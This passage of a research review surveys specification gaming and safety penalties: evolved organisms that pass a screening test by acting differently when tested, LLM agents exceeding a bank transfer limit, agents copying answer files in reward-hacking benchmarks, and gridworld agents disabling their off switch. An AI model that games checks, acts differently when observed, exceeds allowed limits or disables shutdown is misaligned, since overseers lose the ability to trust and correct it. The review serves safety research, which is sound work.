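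The paper offers three remedies, further assuming that each additional gain in an attribute adds less value but takes no fewer resources. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list all the attributes. It can also leave no room for improvement, as in the example, where the total of revenue and engagement can't grow without taking from the other two attributes.

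The second remedy is to revise the score regularly so that it includes whatever people currently value most per unit of resources. This works only if the optimizer changes the world slowly relative to how often the score is revised, and doesn't reduce attributes the score omits for no benefit. If it might reduce them needlessly, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

Combining the two remedies gives the best result. In each round, people score the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources and hold the rest constant. In the example, the first round could trade well-being for revenue until both equal 5, and the second could do the same with diversity and engagement. Overall value then reaches its maximum of 20.

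A score can also go wrong because of what it includes, as in the circling bicycle example. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate step keeps the optimizer at that step.

### An elbow-walking robot and organisms that passed a test

One of the best-known examples of specification gaming is a six-legged robot that walked without using its feet. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a robot that could keep walking after losing a leg, so they had a program search in simulation for many different gaits. Each foot could touch the ground 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time, and the program looked for the fastest gait for every combination. It found about 13,000 gaits. The researchers didn't penalize foot contact, although popular accounts often say the robot was told to minimize it.

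One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground. The team thought this was impossible, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). This was harmless, and the search was meant to produce variety. If the requirement had been meant to protect a delicate floor, the elbows might have scratched it while a sensor on the feet recorded no contact.

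Lehman and colleagues also describe a screening test that failed twice. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (small self-copying programs) evolve to cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

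The test environment always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. This time, some organisms had evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying. One that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

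The screening temporarily spoiled an experiment but did no other harm. It failed to control fast copying, and it favored organisms that behaved differently under test, a trait with no obvious advantage without a test. The account doesn't compare copying rates with those of an unscreened population, so it can't show whether the original problem got worse.

Other cases in the collection fit the pattern of the nearest unblocked strategy. To evolve simulated creatures that could jump, researchers first scored the height of the center of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. The researchers then scored how high the creature's lowest block rose, and the new winners were tall poles that toppled over and swung their bases into the air, with scores nearly ten times higher. In another project, a limit on processor use led to programs that obeyed it by sleeping forever,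 which made them useless, though nobody was relying on them.

### Language-model agents with a transfer limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, had two language models handle requests in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The policy required the models to respect the limit's purpose as well as its wording. Each model received the same requests in three settings: it could only write text, it could make transfers with violations recorded but allowed, or it could attempt transfers while the software blocked violations. There were 50 requests of each of five types, for a total of 1,500 trials across both models and all three settings.

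The models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both already old when the study appeared. When they could make transfers, they attempted or completed violations at these rates:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as calling a transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming special authority | 44% | 26% |
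| Describing an emergency | 12% | 18% |

In some cases, an agent followed the wording of the limit but defeated its purpose. Yu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the rates combine these cases with plain attempts to exceed the limit.

The abstract reports perfect compliance when the models could only write text. The results show this for Llama, but Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in 2% to 18% of responses to three types of request. A model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so the increase in violations once the models had tools is partly a result of the study's design. The study didn't test the models without the limit, so it can't show that the limit caused larger or more harmful transfers.

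Newer models have broken rules too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 leading models under pressure to meet performance targets. Depending on the model, they violated ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so in at least a quarter.

### How often do bans fail?

The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues show that bans can fail in many ways, but not how often they fail. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32. Nobody submits a story about a ban that worked. If one ban in a thousand failed in a surprising way, 100,000 experiments would still produce 100 anecdotes. Failures are also underreported, because researchers often fix them quietly and never publish them.

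Even some of the paper's stories end with a successful ban. The team whose programs slept forever eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviors, and Ofria's third attempt succeeded.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models on tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut, such as a file containing the answers. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. When Thaman made the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing the folder that held the answers, the rate of exploits fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks. In one case, an agent that had copied the answers did the work honestly once they were gone.

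This result is much better than Liu and colleagues', and two differences may explain it. Thaman didn't train the models against the new restrictions, so they had no chance to learn ways around them over many rounds. The models could also solve the tasks honestly, so an honest solution could be the next-best option once the shortcut was gone. On harder versions of the tasks, even models that had almost never taken shortcuts took them more often.

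## Penalties for side effects: doing nothing, interfering and undoing

Nobody can list every harm an agent might do while pursuing its goal, and an agent that obeys a list of bans may switch to the nearest unblocked strategy. Some researchers have therefore tried penalizing the agent for any change to its surroundings that its task doesn't require, including changes nobody foresaw.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with two examples. In one, a robot has to cross a room, and the shortest path goes through a vase. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but rule out the omelette. A penalty of the right size would save the vase, because the detour loses little reward, and still allow the omelette, because its reward exceeds the penalty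 for breaking the eggs.

At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state after the action, and s′_{t+1} is a baseline state. The deviation d measures how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight on the penalty. Designers intend this penalty, unlike potential-based shaping, to change which policy is best. They have to choose the baseline and the measure of deviation, and a poor choice of either can lead to harm.

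### Baselines and measures of deviation

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the run began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ_r^N under any policy, where N is the number of steps taken to reach y and γ_r is a discount factor. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so once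 the agent has broken one vase, breaking 99 others does not increase the penalty.

Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, with gains counted as zero.

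Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a gridworld, a small world made of squares, where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box down is quickest but jams it in a corner permanently. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Without a penalty, the agent jammed the box. It still did so with the unreachability penalty, because neither push is strictly reversible and both received the maximum penalty. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer path almost every time, which is good evidence that a side-effect penalty can work.

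Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which charges for changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and the goal the designers should have written down is probably one of them. The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

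PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s), with SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The auxiliary goals needn't resemble anything people want. In the gridworlds, five randomly generated ones were enough.

A high rate λ stops the agent from working at all. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so every Q_i for the final move is zero and the penalty equals SCALE. Finishing therefore earns 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

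### The dish and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds with conveyor belts. In the first, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. In the second, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off.

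The table below compares the baselines using invented penalties. With the first two, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step on which the object is intact in only one of the two compared states. Ten steps remain after the object would have reached the end of the belt, and a vase that the agent puts back breaks two steps later than it otherwise would have. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each action that changes whether the object will survive.

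| Baseline | Leave the dish | Remove the dish | Rescue the vase and keep it | Rescue the vase, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Inaction | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the starting-state baseline, eating the sushi counts as damage because the sushi was there at the start. The agent avoids losing 10 points by taking it away from the person, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The inaction baseline prevents this because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

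But the vase breaks in that world too, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty for as long as the rescued vase is whole. Once it has its 50 points, it can minimize further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the rescue only once, when it collects the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would incur a second penalty.

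The trained agents behaved as this reasoning predicts. On a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with a starting-state baseline, and 0 in the vase world with an inaction baseline and discounting. The stepwise baseline did well in both. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty rates between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty, so bad tuning doesn't explain the zeros. In the sushi world both routes earn the same reward, so even a tiny penalty determines which one the agent takes.

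The penalty clearly backfired with the vase. If 0.98 means that about 2% of runs ended with a broken vase, the penalty raised that to 100%, and average harm in the worst tenth of runs rose fivefold. The dish is a weaker case because the worst tenth of runs was already as bad as it could be, though the penalty raised interference from about a fifth of runs to all of them.

Turner and colleagues tested variants of their penalty in five gridworlds. With no penalty, the agent jammed a crate in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch, but it didn't offset or interfere. Penalties with a starting-state baseline protected the crate and the person, but the agent blocked a pallet on its way to someone. With an inaction baseline, the agent passed the first three tests but failed the vase test. Each of these penalties prevented harm in some settings but caused it in another. The full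 version, with a stepwise baseline, passed all five tests.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses because of the off switch. An agent that disables the switch can achieve more than one that has been shut down, so relative reachability, which ignores gains, doesn't penalize disabling it. With this penalty, the agent disabled the switch, as it did with no penalty, so the penalty failed to prevent the harm but didn't cause it.

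### What the stepwise baseline misses

Some effects are delayed. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the fall.

The penalty for disabling the off switch can be very small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the discount factor is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. It would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with being shut down.

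Both research teams fix this with inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline. The dropped vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go.

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), posted under the username Vika, Krakovna later described effects that rollouts don't catch. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. The open door then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. In another, a car accelerates towards its destination while a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along. The penalty for accelerating includes the collision that would follow if the agent then did nothing. The agent receives that penalty whether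 or not it brakes later, and it would probably be penalized further for braking.

In both examples the designers want the agent to undo its own effects, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do so along with the incentive to break the vase. A car rewarded only for arriving would run the light even if there were no penalty, so the harm is again uncontrolled. It would be backfire if the reward alone made braking the best choice and adding a penalty for braking made running the light the best choice instead.

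Vika proposes fixing this by changing the task reward. If the agent earns points only while the task remains done, for example on each step that the vase is off the belt, it earns fewer points if it puts the vase back. Designers can then return to the ordinary inaction baseline, which does give the agent a reason to close the door.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a car with an idle driver crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) adds that the agent may conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Attainable utility preservation penalizes steering heavily, since steering leaves the agent able to do far more than it could after a crash. An agent with no penalty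 would keep driving, but a large enough penalty would make it let go of the wheel and crash. A measure that counted only losses of ability would not penalize steering, but it would not penalize disabling the off switch either.

A better default action, such as following the road, would solve this problem, but defining one for every task is hard. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proves that its method gives the agent no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, but it assumes a default policy is given and leaves how to choose one to later work. Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction.

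Attainable utility preservation can also miss distant side effects. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner noted that breaking vases on the other side of the planet would never affect the agent's own options, so the agent would incur no penalty.

### Penalties in a larger world

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in worlds too complex for anyone to design each trap by hand. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbors it has. The agent moves through the grid, adding or removing cells to complete a task. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, and in some levels "spawners" keep producing yellow cells at random. Neither color affects the task reward. After each run, the software scores side effects by comparing the pattern of cells with the one that would have developed had the agent never acted,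 with 0 meaning no disturbance.

They trained agents with a simple starting-state penalty, charged for every cell that differed from its initial value. In levels without spawners, it lowered green damage at some cost to the task. In levels with spawners where the agent had to remove cells, the results were very different:

| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task done | Green damage | Yellow damage |
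|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the unpenalized agent left the yellow patterns almost untouched. The penalized agents destroyed new yellow cells as they appeared, because each one was a departure from the starting state. This is the sushi failure on a larger scale. It is also displacement, which is easy to overlook here because SafeLife's official safety score counts only green cells and would have shown an improvement. Anyone who valued the two colors equally would call it backfire. At the highest rate, the agents did very little and caused almost no damage.

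On a navigation task, where the agent only had to find the exit, small penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% and 3.4%. Damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and 0.75. The penalties seem to have backfired, possibly because the average run lengthened from 473 steps to 980, and a lost agent damages more patterns. But scores varied widely between runs. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from a company that makes experiment-tracking software, describes a later experiment in which larger penalties tended to reduce side effects in navigation. The damage was still substantial, and no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow region instead of the fragile green one.

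The same article reports a sweep of penalty rates on a task of building patterns among spawners. It combines the results into one score:

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

An agent that stands still for 1,000 steps scores zero, and every trained agent in the sweep scored lower. Some earned fairly high rewards and others had low side effects, but none managed both.

This doesn't show that the penalties did harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes inaction as a reference point inside a penalty from inaction as a standard for judging performance, and the sweep uses it as a standard. For a rough comparison with an unpenalized agent, Wainwright and Eckersley's averages for the same type of task can be put into the formula. They give about −15 with no penalty, −15 at a rate of 0.5, −24 at 1.0 and −12 at 1.5. The unpenalized agent also did worse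 than an idle one, so the penalties mostly failed to prevent harm rather than causing it. The results also depend on the formula, under which an agent that earns half the possible reward and uses all its time needs a side-effect score below 0.19 to do better than an idle one.

In the sweep on the removal task, rates below about 0.35 made little difference. Above that, task performance fell quickly, and side effects dropped to near zero only after it had fallen. Weights & Biases found that both safety and performance suffered at rates between these two drops, so a designer who raised the rate cautiously could end up doing badly on both.

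*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied a better penalty, attainable utility preservation, to SafeLife. It used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On the building task with spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. On the same task, an agent with a starting-state penalty usually wandered erratically and earned no reward.

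The gains were smaller on other tasks. Attainable utility preservation cut side effects by only a quarter on one removal task, and by 37% on a harder building task, where it also lowered the reward. The starting-state penalty prevented more damage in these worlds, which had no spawners, because the agent caused nearly every change. Raising the rate of attainable utility preservation far enough made the agent stop moving. All these scores are averages over green cells, so they are weak evidence about the worst runs.

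### Half-competent agents do the most damage

A penalty can also affect safety by making an agent less skilled. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied how skill relates to damage in SafeLife, using agents with no side-effect penalty. They trained two kinds of agent for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and tested each on 13,000 levels.

More training made the agents better at the task but not reliably safer. The least damaging agent had a side-effect score of 0.23 and passed 4% of levels. The most successful agent had a side-effect score of 0.24 and passed 71%. An agent that acted at random had a side-effect score of 0.69.

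The pattern was clearer when the runs were sorted by reward. For the stronger type of agent, damage rose as reward went from zero to about 40% of the maximum, then fell as reward approached 100%. Burden and colleagues suggest that the most harmful runs are those in which the agent only partly knows what to do. An agent touches little if it is stuck in a loop or heads straight for its goal.

A penalty that turns a skilled agent into a half-skilled one could therefore increase the damage it was meant to prevent. That would fit the navigation results and the bad middle range in the removal sweep. But this explanation is still a guess, because Burden and colleagues didn't vary a penalty, and their levels differed in difficulty as well as in how well the agents did.

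### Language-model agents

Doing nothing remains the easiest way to avoid a penalty. In the *RLVP* experiments, a penalty cut harmful actions without making the agent passive, but in a version with the penalty and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every training run. The paper recommends penalizing specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps. It also recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the safe alternative, such as checking a precondition before acting.

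*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) found a similar collapse in simulations of models that could decline to answer and were penalized for errors. The best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained one answered none. Harm fell in both cases, so neither is an example of backfire, but designers who need the work done will probably lower or remove the penalty.

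Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation for language models. Instead of estimating the agent's ability to achieve other goals, they ask several smaller models to score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action. After each action, the system adjusts the penalty rate:

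λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

Here ℓ_t is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The adjusted rate rises after a violation and falls gradually after safe actions, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labeled unethical actions such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the scoring. The games have no do-nothing option, so the baseline was whichever action broke the fewest ethical rules, according to separate calls to Sonnet that checked each action for violations. This avoids the problem of the idle driver, but only as far as Sonnet recognizes the harms. In one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

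| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations without reducing reward, and stricter targets removed more but reduced reward by increasing amounts. The method therefore lowers average harm compared with the same agent without a penalty. However, it controls only the long-run rate of violations, and Overman and Bayati warn that it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also counts all violations equally, so an agent that commits ten killings in a hundred actions meets a 10% target just as one that commits ten petty thefts does.

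## Simulated robots held to an average harm limit

The standard way to train safe robots in simulation also uses an adjustable penalty rate. Designers set a limit on the average harm per run, and the training algorithm raises the rate when harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below, until the robot meets the limit. Published tests usually report average harm too, so they give little information about the worst runs.

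### How the penalty adjusts

A constrained Markov decision process is the task of maximizing return while keeping average cost within a limit d. "Markov" means that each new state depends only on the current state and the robot's action. In Tetteh and Fleming's version, each run starts from a random state and lasts at most 1,000 steps, and costs are never negative.

Lagrangian training turns that limit into an adjustable penalty. The optimizer maximizes

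R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

and after each batch of runs the algorithm updates the penalty rate:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d)).

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of 25, an η of 0.01 and an average cost of 45, λ rises by 0.2. If the average later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1.

Both formulas use only average harm, so they don't distinguish a robot that causes steady harm from one that causes rare disasters if their averages match. If the two also earn the same return, they score equally, and if the erratic one earns slightly more, the optimizer selects it. This happens because λ applies the same penalty to every unit of harm, so the 200th unit in a disastrous run lowers the robot's score no more than the first unit in a careful one.

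A robot can also meet an average limit while exceeding it in most runs. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives an example with two steps. On each step the robot can move, which adds 1 to both its reward and its cost, or stay still, which adds nothing to either. If the average total cost per run may not exceed 1.8, the best policy moves with a probability of 0.9 on each step. It meets the limit exactly, but 81% of its runs have a total cost of 2. The constraint does no harm here, because every run would have a total cost of 2 without it.

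The danger is greater when a single run can cause far more harm than the average limit. With an average limit of 25, the worst tenth of runs can still average 250 if the other runs cause no harm.

### Five standard algorithms among hazards

Tetteh and Fleming measured how bad the worst tenth actually gets. They trained robots in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks, with five standard algorithms and a budget of 25. Three of the algorithms add a Lagrangian penalty to an ordinary learning algorithm, and the other two, CPO and FOCOPS, enforce the same average limit through different policy updates. Each trained policy then had 100 test runs, with a new layout every time. In the task called PointGoal1, a small robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas:

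| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the limit on average harm, and it hardly did the task. Its average harm was less than half that of the three algorithms with high returns, but its worst runs were no better than theirs. The worst tenth of CPO's runs accounted for almost three-quarters of its total harm, compared with about a quarter for those three.

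The results were worse on two harder tasks, where costs in the worst tenth of runs ranged from 246 to 455 and returns never exceeded 11.1. In the most extreme case, a SAC-Lagrangian robot earned no return, with a cost of 51 on average and 455 in its worst tenth of runs. Despite the title of Tetteh and Fleming's paper, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the robots exceeded the average limit in eight of these nine combinations of algorithm and task. The high costs in the worst runs are therefore partly due to algorithms failing to enforce the limit they were designed to enforce.

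### Stricter constraints on the same robot

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four kinds of stricter constraint. The feasibility method predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. If it can, the robot pursues reward. Otherwise, it only tries to reduce the danger.

The budget method shows the robot what share of its budget it has left. The share starts at 1 and falls by c/25 after a step with cost c. Once it drops below zero, the robot receives a negative reward on each remaining step instead of its task reward. This gives the robot a reason to slow down as it approaches the limit. But the share can never rise, so if the negative reward is always the same size, a robot that has exceeded its budget has no incentive to leave the hazard it is standing in.

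The tail-driven method keeps the Lagrangian penalty but bases λ on bad runs instead of average ones. One version uses the worst tenth of the last ten training runs, which is a single run. Another uses the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

The quantile method predicts a distribution of future costs for each state and action, using 32 points. It penalizes the average of the highest points, so it can discourage a risky move in one place without discouraging movement everywhere.

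The researchers ran the 100-run test on 17 settings in PointGoal1, including one with no constraint. None brought harm in the worst tenth of runs within the limit. As the penalties became stronger, return fell towards zero, while harm in the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. When they repeated the tail-driven and quantile methods on PointButton1, where the robot has to press the correct button, return stayed near zero at every penalty strength and harm in the worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

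Judging whether the constraints backfired requires a comparison with the robot trained without one. Tetteh and Fleming plot that robot as a point on their graphs but don't give its return or costs as numbers. The closest robot with reported figures had a light, fixed penalty of 0.06 per unit of predicted tail cost, on a floor with eight hazards. Its return was 26.8, and its cost in the worst tenth was 177. The three algorithms in the table with similar returns had worst-tenth costs of 110 to 134, so moderate penalties may well have reduced the tail. Stronger penalties often seem to have produced a worse tail than weaker ones, but each setting had only one training run. The evidence supports saying that the constraints left the tail uncontrolled, but it doesn't settle whether they made it worse.

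The robots oddly kept doing harm after they stopped earning reward. They could have stood still, which would normally do no harm unless a robot started in a hazard or something ran into it. Under a strong penalty, standing still would score better than what these robots did, so training had probably failed to find the best policy that the constraint allowed.

The penalties seem to have stopped this robot from learning either to do its task or to do nothing, whereas for the delivery robot in the section on reward shaping, crashing was the best choice. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot needs to drive, so penalizing the harm also discourages the task, but they didn't isolate the cause.

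### The same robot with and without a limit

Yang made the comparison that backfire requires. He trained a similar robot on a floor where the goal and hazards never moved, and each step in a hazard cost 1. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), either with no limit, with a limit of 15 on the average cost, or with the same limit on the average cost of some fraction of the worst runs. He tested each version on 300 runs, 100 from each of three training runs:

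| Limit of 15 applied to | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| All runs | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The ordinary average limit cut average harm by a third but made the worst tenth of runs two and a half times as harmful. This is backfire, but a designer who checked only the average would have approved the robot. The worst tenth accounted for 26% of all harm without a limit and 99% with one. Average harm with the limit was 14.3, so the worst tenth could average at most 143, and it came close to that maximum.

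The table also suggests that the limit alone doesn't explain the harm. Limiting average harm over the worst 90% of runs is almost the same requirement as limiting it over all runs, yet the policy trained that way caused less harm on average, caused much less in its worst runs, and earned a higher return. That policy would also have met the ordinary limit, so the robot trained under the ordinary limit hadn't learned the best policy available to it. As in PointGoal1, the harm seems to have come from poor training under a constraint rather than from a dangerous policy that truly scored best.

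Yang noticed that early in training the robot could get stuck in a hazard and never reach the goal. A robot that still did this in one test out of ten could produce figures like these, though Yang doesn't identify this as the cause. The table also pools the three training runs, so one bad policy could account for all thirty of the worst tests. CPO had the same average limit, and its worst tenth was 58.3, about the same as SAC's with no limit. Yang's result shows that an average limit can make worst-case outcomes worse in practice, but not that it usually does.

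Limiting the worst runs directly worked much better. The strictest version kept average harm in the worst tenth of runs just under 15, about a quarter of what it was with no limit. But the robot's return was negative because it stayed well away from the hazards.

### Robots that only had to run

Tetteh and Fleming found a very different pattern when robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. Each step above the limit cost 1, and the budget was again 25. The table gives the return followed by the average cost of the worst tenth:

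| Robot | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,868 / 0 |
| Hopper | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 877 / 1.0 |
| Ant | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | 2,656 / 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 1,617 / 10.7 |

OQ-SAC combines the quantile method with a fixed penalty rate and optimistic exploration. While gathering experience, it nudges the robot towards actions that might bring high reward and little harm. It kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run for three of the robots and in four out of five for Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it did this with a modest loss of return, while the two Lagrangian methods averaged more than twenty times the budget in their worst tenth.

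On HalfCheetah and Hopper, OQ-SAC didn't need either of its special features to keep the worst tenth within budget. It stayed within budget when it penalized average predicted cost instead of tail cost, and also when it ran without optimistic exploration. Adjusting the penalty rate during training could even be a drawback. In one Ant run that did this, return reached 2,715 partway through but ended at −628.

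A stricter average limit also worked in some cases. SAC-Lagrangian, trained with a limit of 10 instead of 25, kept the HalfCheetah's worst tenth within 25 and earned a reward of 1,693. With a limit of 5, both Lagrangian methods kept the Hopper's worst tenth within 25, but PPO-Lagrangian failed on the HalfCheetah at every limit the researchers tried. Each result comes from one training run. In principle, a strict enough limit always works, since an average of at most 2.5 guarantees a worst tenth within 25, but it is difficult to find a policy that meets such a low average and still performs the task.

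Tetteh and Fleming conclude that robots can limit harm in the worst runs when safe runs are both frequent and rewarding. With OQ-SAC, all of HalfCheetah's test runs stayed within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, safe runs earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, only 7% of runs were both safe and high-return.

This explanation is partly true by definition. If the worst ten of 100 runs average no more than 25, at least 91 runs must be within the budget, and the average return can be high only if most of those are rewarding. It is harder to explain why runs that are both within budget and rewarding are common in one kind of task and rare in another. A running robot can probably hold its speed slightly below the limit and keep most of its reward, whereas a robot among hazards has no single setting to adjust.

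To test the role of hazards, the researchers trained one OQ-SAC robot in PointGoal1 for each of five hazard counts. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth of runs rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, return dropped to 6.8 and the average cost of the worst tenth reached 397. The robot with two hazards didn't fit the trend. Its return was slightly below zero, and it had the fewest unsafe runs of the five, staying within budget in 94% of runs. But the average cost of its worst tenth was 116, which means that its six unsafe runs averaged at least 177.

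None of the five met the tail limit, so the experiment can't show where control becomes possible. Every success in the study came from a running task and every complete failure from a navigation task, but these tasks differ in many ways besides how often safe runs are rewarding. Most results also rest on three training runs, with only ten test runs per tail estimate.

### Penalties that target the worst runs

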